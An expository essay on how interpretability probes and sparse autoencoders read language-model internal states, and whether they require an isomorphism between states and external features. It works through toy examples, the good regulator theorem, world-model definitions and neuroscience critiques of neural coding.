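# Do interpretability probes assume an isomorphism between internal states and external features?

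## How probes and sparse autoencoders read a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal workings. One of their standard tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to read off some fact about the text or the world, such as whether the sentence "The city of Paris is in France." is true. An isomorphism between activity and truth would pair each truth value with exactly one pattern of activity, and each pattern with one truth value. Some researchers in neuroscience, philosophy and the study of recurrent networks argue that no stable correspondence of this kind exists. Whether that would matter to probes, or to a newer tool called the sparse autoencoder, depends on what the two tools compute.

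### Internal states

A neural network computes in layers, and its activity at each layer is a vector, or list of numbers. An internal state is the vector at one layer for one time step or, in a language model, one token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model with 32 layers, each internal state holds 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The experimenter hopes to use the state to read an external feature, which is a property of the world or of the input text that has definite values, such as true and false.

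In a recurrent network, each state depends on the one before it. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, described a simple and influential design. After every time step the network copies the activity of its hidden units, the ones between input and output, into a set of context units. At the next step the hidden units receive the new input and the copy together. Writing x for the input and s for the state, the rule is

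sₜ = g(U·xₜ + V·sₜ₋₁ + c)

where U and V are matrices of weights, c is a vector of constants, and g is a nonlinear function that keeps the activity within bounds. Since sₜ₋₁ depends in turn on xₜ₋₁ and sₜ₋₂, and so on back to the start, the whole history of inputs can leave a trace in the present state.

Elman's smallest demonstration used a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two before it, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The network had one input unit and two hidden units, and had to predict the next bit. When the second bit of a triple is 1, the third is the opposite of the first, so the network cannot predict it from the current input alone and must also use the copied state. After 600 passes through the stream, the network's error fell at every third bit, where the sequence was predictable, and stayed high elsewhere.

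Most current language models are transformers, which do without the copied state. A transformer keeps a separate state for every token at every layer. An operation called attention lets the state at one token draw on the states at other tokens, with weights that the network computes afresh for each text. In models that generate text the attention is causal, meaning that a token's state can draw on earlier tokens and never on later ones. For the state at token t, one layer up, this gives

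sₜ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = F⁽ˡ⁾(s₁⁽ˡ⁾, s₂⁽ˡ⁾, …, sₜ⁽ˡ⁾)

with F standing for everything layer l does. The state at the last token can therefore carry information from anywhere in the text. For this reason Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for the truth of the Paris sentence in the state at its final full stop. The full stop is the same token in every sentence of their collection; the states differ because of what comes before it.

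### The linear probe

A probe starts from examples whose answers are already known. The city sentences come from a collection that Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used to look for a "truth direction" inside language models. Poulis and colleagues took 1,594 of them, half true and half false, ran each through the model without asking it anything, and stored the state at the full stop. The probe then converts a state into a probability:

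p(true) = σ(w·s + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each number in the state, and w·s is the sum of the activations multiplied by their weights. The constant b shifts this sum up or down. The logistic function σ converts the resulting score, w·s + b, into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. In the space of states, the points where the score is zero form a flat boundary at right angles to w, with "true" on one side and "false" on the other. Poulis and colleagues omit b but first subtract the average training state μ from every state, which is equivalent to setting b = −w·μ.

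Training adjusts w to make the probabilities agree with the labels. The usual measure of disagreement, cross-entropy, is −log p for a true sentence and −log(1 − p) for a false one, so a confident wrong answer increases it far more than a hesitant one. Poulis and colleagues reduced cross-entropy over 1,000 small steps on 1,116 sentences (70 per cent of the total) and kept the remaining 478 for the test.

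The probe has to be tested on held-out sentences because, with 4,096 weights and only 1,116 examples, some choice of w and b will almost always fit the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Success on sentences the probe wasn't trained on suggests that it has found a regularity in the states. Poulis and colleagues measure this success by the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For plain city sentences, the probes scored close to 1 from the fourth layer on.

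Training a network to predict text can lead it to separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces this effect in a single-layer transformer and identifies one way it can arise. In the training data, true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so a network that registered whether earlier statements were true could predict later tokens better. The toy network memorised individual facts first and developed the linear separation only with much longer training. The paper demonstrates this in one simple setting, though it also reports some supporting experiments on pretrained models.

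*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces probing to neuroscience, where Cox and Savoy in 2003 and Kamitani and Tong in 2005 trained classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person was seeing. Several groups applied the idea to artificial networks in 2016. The paper defines a probe as a supervised model that finds the best mapping between a system's activity and a set of target features defined independently of the system. A decoder maps the activity to the feature, as the truth probe does, while an encoding model maps the feature to the activity and measures how much of the activity the feature accounts for. Neuroscientists use both, but probes of artificial networks have nearly always been decoders.

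### The sparse autoencoder

It is not obvious that a weighted sum should be enough to recover something like truth, given how nonlinear these networks are. The idea rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of internal states. *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) gives a stronger version, in which every state is approximately a sum of such directions, one for each feature present in the input, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient.

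If states really are sums of this kind, one might hope to recover the directions without naming any of the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder attempts this. It is a small network that takes an internal state as its input and learns to produce the same state as its output, under the restriction that only a few of the units in between may be active at once. Let the state s have n numbers and let there be m units in between, with m much larger than n. The encoder computes their activations,

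f = φ(A·s + a)

where A and a are learned weights and φ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The vector f is the sparse code. A second step rebuilds the state as a weighted sum:

ŝ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Each d is a direction in the space of states, c is a constant vector, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. One unit of the autoencoder, with its direction and its activation, is a latent. The direction stays fixed once training is over, and the activation changes from state to state. (The vocabulary is awkward here: an encoding model of the brain starts from the external feature, while the encoder of an autoencoder starts from the activity.)

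Training pushes for two things at once, an accurate reconstruction and a short code. In the form that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use as their starting point, the quantity to minimise is

‖s − ŝ‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f)

with λ setting the price of each active latent. Earlier work, such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), charged for the sum of the activations instead of their number. Another variant, TopK, imposes a cap: it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. McDougall and colleagues mostly use a function called JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and silences it below that.

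The sparsity penalty matters when a dictionary can reconstruct a state equally well in more than one way. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the state (3, 4) exactly from the first two directions, with activations 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with activation 5. The penalty is lower for the single latent, whether it counts active latents (one against two) or adds up activations (five against seven). Training applies this penalty over billions of states, so it also affects which directions the dictionary learns.

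In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models, using 4 to 16 billion tokens of text for each autoencoder. The smallest model's states have 2,304 dimensions, and its largest dictionaries hold about a million directions, roughly 455 per dimension. In the follow-up for the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues aimed for 10 to 150 active latents per state. Nothing in the training refers to truth, cities or any other external feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that whether the result recovers some specified structure is a separate question.

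### Interventions and labels

Both methods described so far only observe the network. A probe can succeed on held-out sentences by using information that the network itself never uses, so researchers often intervene as well, changing an internal state and looking at the effect on the network's output. Chalmers (2025) describes a well-known case in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that probes could read the board from its internal states, including whether a black tile lay on a given square. When they altered a state so that it corresponded to a white tile on that square, the network made moves that suited a white tile there.

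With an autoencoder, the natural intervention is to change one latent's activation, say from f to f′, and to add the difference along its direction:

s′ = s + (f′ − f)·d

Replacing the state with an edited reconstruction would also discard the part of the state that the dictionary failed to capture, so any change in the output would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of that loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend the additive form, but they caution that the edited state may still be one that the network would never reach by itself.

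Interventions also help researchers work out what a latent represents, since latents, unlike probes, come without labels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which is to collect the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and ask a person or another language model what they have in common. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's language models. One latent responded strongly to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it, and weakly to other famous bridges. When the researchers amplified this latent, the model brought up the bridge in answer to a wide range of unrelated questions. Few latents are this clear. By Chalmers's account, just under half of those in the study seemed interpretable, with Claude itself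 as the interpreter.

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a latent's label as a hypothesis that must predict when the latent will be active on inputs the annotator has not seen, including near misses. As Davies and Khakzar note, the annotation must also be redone for every new model, layer or dictionary. A set of labelled sentences, by contrast, can be reused for any number of probes. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for what the autoencoder learns, to distinguish it from the conceptual features that the model's states supposedly contain. Many earlier papers use "feature" for both.

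The two methods therefore bring in the external feature at opposite stages. The truth probe started from 1,594 sentences already labeled true or false, and a high score means "true" because of those labels. The Golden Gate latent had its direction and its pattern of activations before anyone connected it with the bridge.

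## One-to-one, many-to-one and one-to-many: the kinds of correspondence

The truth probe of Poulis and colleagues assigns one of two labels to each sentence, but nearly every one of their 1,594 sentences produces a different internal state at its full stop. Hundreds of states therefore share the label "true", which rules out an isomorphism between states and labels. The probe still works, and it relies on a weaker kind of correspondence. There are several weaker kinds, and their names are similar.

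### Functions and structure-preserving maps

A function assigns to every element of one set exactly one element of another. For example, the function that takes a city to its country sends Paris and Lyon to France and Rome to Italy. It is not one-to-one, because two cities go to the same country. A function is onto a set if it reaches every element of that set, so this one is onto {France, Italy} but not onto {France, Italy, Spain}. The reverse rule, from country to city, is not a function, because it would assign two cities to France. If the list of cities contains only Paris, Rome and Madrid, the original function is both one-to-one and onto {France, Italy, Spain}, and the reverse rule is a function too.

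So far the sets have no structure. A homomorphism is a function that also preserves some operation or relation. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, a paper from cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), give the standard condition from algebra. If δ combines elements of the set E, and δ′ combines elements of the set F, then a function h from E to F is a homomorphism when

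h(δ(x, y)) = δ′(h(x), h(y)) for all x and y in E

A map h is a homomorphism if combining two elements and then applying h gives the same result as applying h to each and then combining the results. Suppose h sends every whole number to "even" or "odd". It sends 3 and 5 to "odd" and their sum to "even", which matches the rule that odd plus odd is even. This h discards almost everything about a number, but addition still works on what remains. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that is one-to-one and onto, so it discards nothing. The logarithm, for example, pairs the positive numbers with all the real numbers and turns multiplication into addition, which is why a slide rule can multiply by adding lengths.

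An isomorphism between sets with relations must preserve the relation in both directions. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with the relation "is a factor of" are isomorphic to the blood groups O, A, B and AB with the relation "can donate to". The isomorphism sends 1 to O, 2 to A, 3 to B and 6 to AB. 2 is a factor of 6 and A can donate to AB, while 2 and 3 are not factors of each other and A and B cannot donate to each other. Now suppose the second set is the same four numbers with the relation "is no larger than", and the map sends each number to itself. This map is one-to-one and onto, and it preserves the relation, since a factor is never larger than its multiple. But it is not an isomorphism, because 2 is smaller than 3 without being a factor of it.

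Whether two things are isomorphic therefore depends on which structure someone has chosen to compare. Conant and Ashby list several rival definitions of isomorphism for machines alone, and admit that an author could make almost any claim of isomorphism true by adjusting the definitions. Some philosophers treat relation-preserving maps as the basis of what a state represents. A yes-or-no feature such as truth has little structure to preserve beyond "same" and "different", so for a probe it mainly matters which states go with which values.

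### Which way the map runs

The meaning of "many-to-one" depends on the direction of the map. The encoding is the relation from feature values to the internal states they produce, and a decoder goes from internal states to feature values. A fixed decoder is one the experimenter applies unchanged in every context.

Someone who calls the mapping between states and features "many-to-one" may mean either the decoder or the encoding. A many-to-one decoder maps several states to one value. The truth probe does this without losing anything the experimenter wanted. A many-to-one encoding maps several values to one state. This is far more serious, because the decoder has to give a single answer for that state and will be wrong whenever a different value produced it.

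Descriptive names are safer for the two cases. In *one value, several states*, the same feature value produces different internal states in different contexts. In *one state, several values*, the same internal state occurs with different feature values in different contexts. A network can show one of these, both or neither. A single value can produce several states because the feature is only one part of the input. The complete input, including the context, determines the state, at least in a network without randomness.

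A perfect decoder exists exactly when no state goes with more than one value. If every state has a single value, the decoder can simply report it; if some state has two, any answer will sometimes be wrong. More generally, the best accuracy that any fixed decoder can reach is

best accuracy = Σₛ maxᵥ P(s, v)

where P(s, v) is how often state s and value v occur together. For each state, the best decoder reports whichever value accompanies it most often. Spreading a value over more states does no damage to this sum as long as the states of different values stay apart.

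The formula does not limit how complicated the decoder may be. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two different texts will rarely produce exactly the same state, so a decoder that memorised every state could usually be perfect on any finite collection of texts. Such a decoder would be useless on new text. A more informative test is how well a restricted decoder performs on states outside that collection.

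### A lamp in two contexts

A small example shows how these cases differ. A lamp is off (F = 0) or on (F = 1). A context C, such as day or night, is also 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally frequent. The experimenter wants to read F from the internal state.

Suppose the state is the pair (F, C), where F is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, and C can be 0 or 1 in either case. Four states then correspond to two lamp values, so the mapping is not one-to-one. A linear decoder with weights 1 and 0 and the constant −½ is still right 100% of the time, because its score, F − ½, is positive exactly when the lamp is on.

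Suppose instead that the network keeps only F XOR C, the exclusive-or of lamp and context. State 0 occurs both when the lamp is off in context 0 and when it is on in context 1. Only four fixed decoders are possible: always answer 0, always answer 1, copy the state, or reverse it. Each is right for two of the four combinations of lamp and context, so each scores 50%. The formula also gives ¼ + ¼ = 50%.

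An experimenter who worked only in context 0 would not notice this, because F XOR C equals F there. A decoder trained in that context learns to copy the state and scores 100%, including on held-out examples. In context 1 the state is the opposite of F, so the same decoder scores 0%. An average over both contexts can also hide the problem if one of them is rare. If context 0 made up 95% of the data, copying the state would score 95% overall. Probes of language models can have a similar problem within a single conversation.

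A score of 0% is oddly informative, since reversing the answers would make it 100%. The decoder lacks only the context. Suppose, then, that the state is the pair (F XOR C, C), and call its two numbers x and y. The expression x + y − 2xy equals F in all four combinations, so a nonlinear decoder scores 100%. A linear decoder has a score of the form L(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y + b, and for any choice of weights

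L(0, 0) + L(1, 1) = L(1, 0) + L(0, 1)

because both sides come to w₁ + w₂ + 2b. The lamp is off in the two states on the left and on in the two states on the right. A decoder that was always right would need two negative scores on the left and two positive ones on the right, and then the sums could not be equal. At least one combination in four must go wrong, which puts the ceiling at 75%. The score x + y − ½ reaches it, failing only at (1, 1).

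A probe trained only in context 0 does even worse. Because y is always 0 in that context, the weight on y doesn't affect the probe's predictions during training. If that weight starts at zero, it stays at zero, and the probe learns to copy x. It then scores 0% in context 1, even though the state contains all the information needed for the right answer.

| Internal state | States per lamp value | Lamp values per state | Best fixed decoder | Best linear decoder | Linear decoder trained in context 0, tested in context 1 |
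|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) (F, C) | 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (b) F XOR C | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| (c) (F XOR C, C) | 2 | 1 | 100% | 75% | 0% |

Every row has two states per lamp value, so the decoding failures cannot come from one value having several states. No fixed decoder can recover the lamp value from F XOR C, because each state occurs with both lamp values. With (F XOR C, C), only decoders that are linear or were trained on too few contexts fail, and a more flexible decoder with broader training data would recover the lamp value.

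The example also shows that an isomorphism would not be enough for a linear probe. Matching each pair (F, C) with (F XOR C, C) is one-to-one and preserves the operation of combining two pairs by exclusive-or, number by number. The states of (c) are therefore isomorphic to the lamp and its context with respect to that operation. But a linear probe depends on weighted sums of ordinary numbers, which the matching does not preserve.

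### Three links between the world and a label

The lamp example skips a step, because a language model receives only text about the lamp. Three links connect the lamp to the label: world to input text, input text to internal state, and internal state to label.

The sentence "Anna pressed the switch" leaves open whether the lamp is now on. It could begin a story in which the lamp has just gone on or one in which it has just gone off. The network receives the same text in both cases, so it computes the same state, and no decoder can use that state to tell the two stories apart. This is a case of *one state, several values*, but the ambiguity is already in the text. It would remain even if the network retained every word and mapped texts to states one-to-one.

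By contrast, "The lamp is on.", if true, establishes that the lamp is on. If a probe fails here, the network may have dropped the information before the probed layer, in which case an earlier layer or another token may still hold it. Or the state may hold the information in a form that the probe cannot read, as in (c), and a different decoder would succeed. "The light is on." and "La lampe est allumée." describe the same lamp in other words and will normally produce other states. This correspondence, *one value, several states*, is harmless by itself.

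The link from world to text matters more for some features than for others. Whether a text is in French depends only on the text. The truth of "The city of Paris is in France." depends on the world too, but geography is the same for every sentence in the collection, so the words alone determine the label. "It is raining" has no definite truth value without a time and a place, and the text may contain neither. In such cases the input can leave facts about the world undetermined, but this is no reason to doubt that the internal state records the input well.

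### A world model as a simple map out of the state

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, build these links into a definition of "world model", a term that researchers often use loosely. (Li is the Kenneth Li of the Othello experiment.) Let W be the possible conditions of the world, X the possible inputs, Z the internal states at some layer and Y the outputs. An observation function α takes the world to an input. The network up to the chosen layer, f₁, takes the input to an internal state, and the remainder, f₂, takes that state to an output. The states contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ₁ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

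φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

where the functions on the right apply in order from right to left. There are thus two routes from the world to M. One goes straight there through φ₁, which simplifies the world. The other goes through the input and the internal state and ends with the decoder g. When both routes always give the same result, mathematicians say that the diagram of arrows commutes.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. W is the real living room, α is the robot's camera, and the network turns camera images into motor signals. M is the robot's situation on a simple floor plan. If the network contains this model, decoding the network's internal state gives the same position on the plan as looking at the real room. The maps from room to plan and from internal state to plan can both be many-to-one. Changing the curtains doesn't change the floor plan, and many different internal states may decode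 to the same position.

Li and colleagues describe M as "a kind of homomorphic image" of the process behind the data. They use the term informally, since their equation names no operation or relation that φ₁ must preserve. The equation is informative only because g and φ₁ must be "simple". Otherwise, anyone could choose an arbitrary g, define φ₁ as g ∘ f₁ ∘ α, and the equation would hold automatically. Both functions must therefore come from classes that the researcher fixes in advance. For g, the class might be linear functions, which gives the linear probe, or functions that read off a single neuron. For φ₁, when no one can describe the world mathematically, Li and colleagues accept functions that people can understand, which in practice often means labels from human annotators. They also require the equation to hold only approximately, since trained networks are rarely perfect.

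The definition gives the expected answers for the lamp when M is the value of F. The state (F, C) contains a model of the lamp with a linear g. The state F XOR C doesn't contain one for any g. The state (F XOR C, C) contains one if g can be a small nonlinear network, but not if g must be linear. Whether a network contains a world model therefore depends partly on which decoders are allowed.

Simplicity alone would admit some uninteresting cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them. A world model counts as *learned* only if no comparably simple function of the raw input would work as well. This condition is hard to meet because counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough linear directions for gender or for the relation between a country and its capital. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that linear probes could read places and dates from the states of language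 models, but Li and colleagues argue that more work is needed to show that the models learned this structure rather than inheriting it from the statistics of their input.

Another of their examples concerns a physical system with n variables, of which an observer records a single number at each time step. Each number omits most of the information about the system's state, but Floris Takens proved that a window of 2n + 1 consecutive readings is generally enough to reconstruct the whole state, up to a smooth and reversible change of coordinates. A network that predicts the next reading may then appear to have discovered the hidden system, even though the sequence of readings already contained it. The theorem also shows that whether an input determines the state of the world can depend on whether it includes one observation or a history of them.

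The model must also not be a trivial consequence of the output, a condition that Li and colleagues call *emergent*. For example, a representation of sentiment in a network trained to report sentiment would not qualify. A *causal* world model must also predict some varying aspect of what the network does, because a decoder may pick up information that the later layers ignore. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one, so the neuron controlled the tone even though it did not determine the next character.

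Finally, a world model can be *local*, meaning that the equation holds only under some conditions of the world. Li and colleagues speculate that a general-purpose system can have at best local models, which would be a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use one probe everywhere. The state F XOR C contains one local model of the lamp in context 0, where g copies the state, and another in context 1, where g reverses it. Each satisfies the definition within its own context, but no fixed decoder works in both.

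### Does good performance require an isomorphic model?

Li and colleagues look for a model inside the network rather than inferring one from success at a task. They note that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a lookup table, and that calling the table a model of the game would not be helpful. Conant and Ashby, by contrast, had argued from performance to model. Their abstract claims that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated", and they applied this conclusion to the brain, arguing that it has to model its environment. Li and colleagues used the idea of a model as an isomorphism as a point of reference for their own definition, though they consider the premises of Conant and Ashby's theorem very unlikely to hold in realistic settings.

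The theorem itself is also much weaker than the abstract. A system produces an event S, the regulator responds with R, and the two together determine an outcome Z = ψ(R, S). For a thermostat, S might be the temperature outside, R the decision to heat or cool, and Z the temperature of the room. The best regulator is the one that makes the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

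Suppose a regulator sometimes meets the same event s with response r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and the two responses lead to different outcomes. One of those outcomes is at least as common overall as the other. If the regulator always chose the response to s that leads to that outcome, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes for the same event. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Removing it leaves exactly one response for each event, which gives a mapping h from S to R.

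That is only a function, and it need not be one-to-one. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, an online exposition of the proof, notes that h may even be constant. If a single response produces the desired outcome whatever the system does, then a regulator that always gives that response is optimal, and its behaviour carries no information about the system. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, another online essay, calls the original paper's title and summary exceptionally misleading. The theorem is also hard to use in support of probing because h runs from the system to the regulator, which is the direction of encoding. A probe needs the reverse mapping, which a many-to-one h does not provide.

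Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator, including needlessly complex ones. In their version, an observer assigns to each state of the regulator a set of conditions its environment might be in, and the regulator no longer has to resemble the system. When the regulator acts and receives a new observation, the set assigned to its next state must include every condition still possible given the old set and the new evidence. The theorem shows that an observer can interpret any successful regulator in this way.

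Sets of possible lamp values are a natural way to handle the ambiguous sentence about Anna. Before reading anything, a reader has to allow for both values, so the set is {on, off}. "Anna pressed the switch" swaps the two possibilities, so the set is still {on, off}. "The room went dark" reduces it to {off}. A state that goes with both lamp values fits this scheme because it corresponds to exactly one set, {on, off}.

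Such an interpretation is easy to find, however, as Virgo and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state, so the observer must assign it the same set of possibilities forever and the "model" is trivial. A detective who rules out suspects one by one is at the other extreme. Virgo and colleagues also stress that a system usually admits many interpretations and that the observer, not the system, chooses among them. A probe leaves less room for that choice, since the experimenter fixes the labels beforehand and the decoder can fail on sentences it wasn't trained on.

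## Arguments from the brain that neural states do not map the world

Neuroscientists were matching neural activity to labelled stimuli long before anyone trained a probe on a language model. In a typical experiment, a researcher shows an animal a bar at various orientations and records how often a neuron in its visual cortex fires. Many such neurons fire most at one preferred orientation. The graph of firing rate against orientation is called a tuning curve, and neuroscientists cite it as grounds for saying that the neuron "encodes" orientation. Critics object to this description for several reasons. Some of their arguments, if sound, would rule out a fixed decoder. Others concern only what people conclude from a decoder's success, so they would apply even if the decoder were perfect.

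### Brette's case against neural codes

In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, the neuroscientist Brette (2018) distinguishes three senses of "code". In the technical sense, a neuron encodes orientation if its activity varies with orientation, so an experimenter could infer one from the other. In the representational sense, the activity represents the orientation for the animal. In the causal sense, other brain areas decode the activity and respond to it. A tuning curve supports only the technical claim, and Brette thinks even that claim is weaker than it sounds.

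1. A tuning curve describes one experiment, with a certain contrast, bar size, background and task.
2. Under other conditions the same orientation can produce a different firing rate, and different orientations can produce the same rate.
3. The firing rate does not carry the information about which conditions hold.
4. Therefore the firing rate alone does not determine the orientation, except within the experiment.

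More than two dozen commentaries appeared with the article. One of them, by the psychologist Rahnev, in *The Bayesian brain*, puts the second premise into symbols. Models of perception often assume a probability P(r | S) of each response r given the stimulus S. Rahnev argues that the correct expression is

P(r | S, Θ)

where Θ stands for everything else that affects the neuron's firing, such as the colour of the bar, the lighting, the animal's attention and its metabolic state. Dozens of these variables can differ in any real situation.

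The argument claims both that one feature value can correspond to several neural states and that one neural state can correspond to several feature values. Only the second would prevent a decoder from reliably recovering the feature. For example, if a neuron at low contrast fires 20 times a second for a vertical bar and 10 times for a tilted one, and doubling the contrast doubles both rates, then a rate of 20 can mean either a vertical bar at low contrast or a tilted bar at high contrast. If the four combinations of orientation and contrast are equally common, the best fixed decoder identifies the orientation correctly 75% of the time.

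A second neuron with the opposite preference would fire 10 times a second for the vertical bar and 20 times for the tilted one, and its rate would also double with contrast. With both neurons, the vertical bar produces the states (20, 10) and (40, 20), and the tilted bar produces (10, 20) and (20, 40). Each orientation still has two states, but every state now belongs to only one orientation. The first rate minus the second is positive exactly when the bar is vertical, so a linear decoder is always right without knowing the contrast.

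So the third premise may be true of one neuron and false of a population. In their commentary, Lehky and Sereno recommended population responses and the relations between them. In *Neural coding*, his reply to the commentaries, Brette (2019) objects that "a vector is no more structured than a scalar". This objection is about representation and doesn't affect the point about decoding, since a vector can distinguish conditions that a single number confuses. Whether it does so in practice is an empirical question. The example works because contrast affects both neurons alike. If dozens of conditions each affected different neurons in their own way, a single weighted sum might not work.

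The tuning of neurons in the primary visual cortex changes with the animal's task, which is a harder case for the population reply. Gilbert and Li, who reviewed this effect in 2013, noted that the meaning of the activity therefore depends on what the animal is doing. They suggested that higher areas of the brain can interpret the activity correctly because those areas sent the instruction that changed the tuning. This resembles the lamp whose state is F XOR C, read by someone who has kept a separate note of C. Brette asks what happens if a neuron receives instructions from several higher areas at once, and what would coordinate them. This is a fair question about brains, but an experimenter who knows the task can give that information to the decoder as an extra input.

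### Heart cells and the missing reader

Heart cells, like neurons, produce electrical spikes, and they spike more often when an animal runs faster. In the technical sense, they therefore encode running speed. Hardly anyone would want to say this, but it is difficult to explain why not. Schultz and Gava, who defend neural coding in their commentary, define neural codes as the rules by which sensory events map on to neural activity. They reject the heart example because it uses the wrong variables and so is not a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette replies that they have assumed what they needed to define, since their definition does not explain why running speed is a wrong variable for the heart if orientation is a right one for the visual cortex.

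One possible answer appeals to function. Biologists say that the heart's function is to circulate blood and the kidneys' is to clean it, even though the goals belong to the whole organism. Similarly, a theory of coding could include only variables that matter to the animal's survival and that the neurons have the function of tracking. Heart cells would fail this test because their function is to pump blood at the rate the body needs. But the test requires evidence about function, which a tuning curve does not provide.

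The heart example makes sense as decoding, because heart rate predicts speed on a treadmill. It will mislead when a frightened animal is standing still, a case of *one state, several values*. Excellent accuracy on the treadmill would therefore show neither that the decoder works elsewhere nor that the heart has the function of indicating speed.

Brette gives a real example of this kind of mistake from hearing research. Humans and many other mammals locate high-pitched sounds mainly by the difference in intensity between the two ears. For decades the accepted view was that neurons in the lateral superior olive, in the brainstem, compute this difference, because their firing rates rose or fell steadily with it. The rates also varied with the difference in arrival time, the overall level and the spectrum of the sound, but only a few researchers mentioned this. In 2018 Franken and colleagues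 found that experimenters had mistakenly recorded from interneurons, so the correlation with intensity difference came from those cells. The principal neurons, which send signals on to other areas, fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side, so the experimenters had missed them. Probes can mislead in a similar way when they pick up information that the network's later layers do not use.

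In the representational part of his argument, Brette observes that a code informs only someone who already knows what its symbols refer to. Morse code, for instance, is useless to a listener without the table of letters. An experimenter can draw up such a table by presenting known stimuli, but the animal has access to the stimuli only through its own neural activity, so it cannot learn about the world by looking up that activity in a table.

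Sensory adaptation further complicates the mapping between neural activity and the world. Many sensory neurons gradually fire less when a stimulus stays constant, so the same stimulus value corresponds to different firing rates over time. Neuroscientists sometimes describe adaptation as a way of transmitting more information. Brette points out that this holds only for a reader who knows how the code is changing. The experimenter knows this, but researchers would have to show that the rest of the brain also compensates for the change.

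Brette's argument is about what neural activity means to the animal, and it would apply even if states and stimuli were isomorphic. Bickhard, who co-wrote one of the commentaries, draws the more general conclusion that correspondence cannot be representation. But in reply to de-Wit and colleagues, who had proposed asking what the brain could decode from its own activity, Brette concedes that "decode" is only a metaphor when applied to the brain but literally describes what the experimenter does. This concession is important for probes, which are experimenters' decoders in this literal sense. A probe comes with a table of labels, and its success does not depend on whether any part of the network reads the states in the same way.

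### Gears, parking spaces and causes

Brette's third objection is that talk of neural codes implies a causal chain, in which the stimulus causes activity in one brain area, which causes activity in the next, until the animal acts. But brains are full of feedback, and an animal's actions change what it senses next. He argues that if the parts of a system all influence one another, a list of one-way links between pairs of parts will not explain the behaviour of the whole.

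Barack and Jaegle (2019) reply that Brette has misdescribed the causal claims involved. They say that explaining a system by breaking it into parts is coherent, and that coding analyses of this type are essential for building models of the brain. They add that a system can be circular overall even if the relations between pairs of its elements are one-way. Brette answers with the example of three gears, each meshed with the other two. Meshed gears must turn in opposite directions, and three gears cannot all turn opposite to one another, so the three are locked. Studying them in pairs would not reveal this, because any two alone would turn.

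The example shows that facts about pairs can leave out a fact about the whole, but not that the facts about pairs are false or useless. The explanation of why the gears lock uses the rule that neighbours turn in opposite directions, together with how the gears are arranged. Barack and Jaegle can accept that an analysis by parts needs an account of how the parts fit together.

His other example bears more directly on interventions. An office car park has ten spaces for twelve employees. Those who arrive early always find a space, and any employee who starts coming earlier will find one too. Observation and intervention both indicate that arriving early causes success in parking. The boss concludes that everyone should get up earlier, but this would not help because there would still be only ten spaces. The intervention showed only what happens when one employee comes earlier and the others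 keep to their habits. Likewise, when a researcher changes an internal state of a language model and the output changes as predicted, the result shows what that change does with everything else held fixed. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it may not show how the whole network arrives at its answers.

None of these arguments includes the claim that one value can correspond to several states, or that one state can correspond to several values. A decoder can infer one gear's position from another's even if no one understands the machine.

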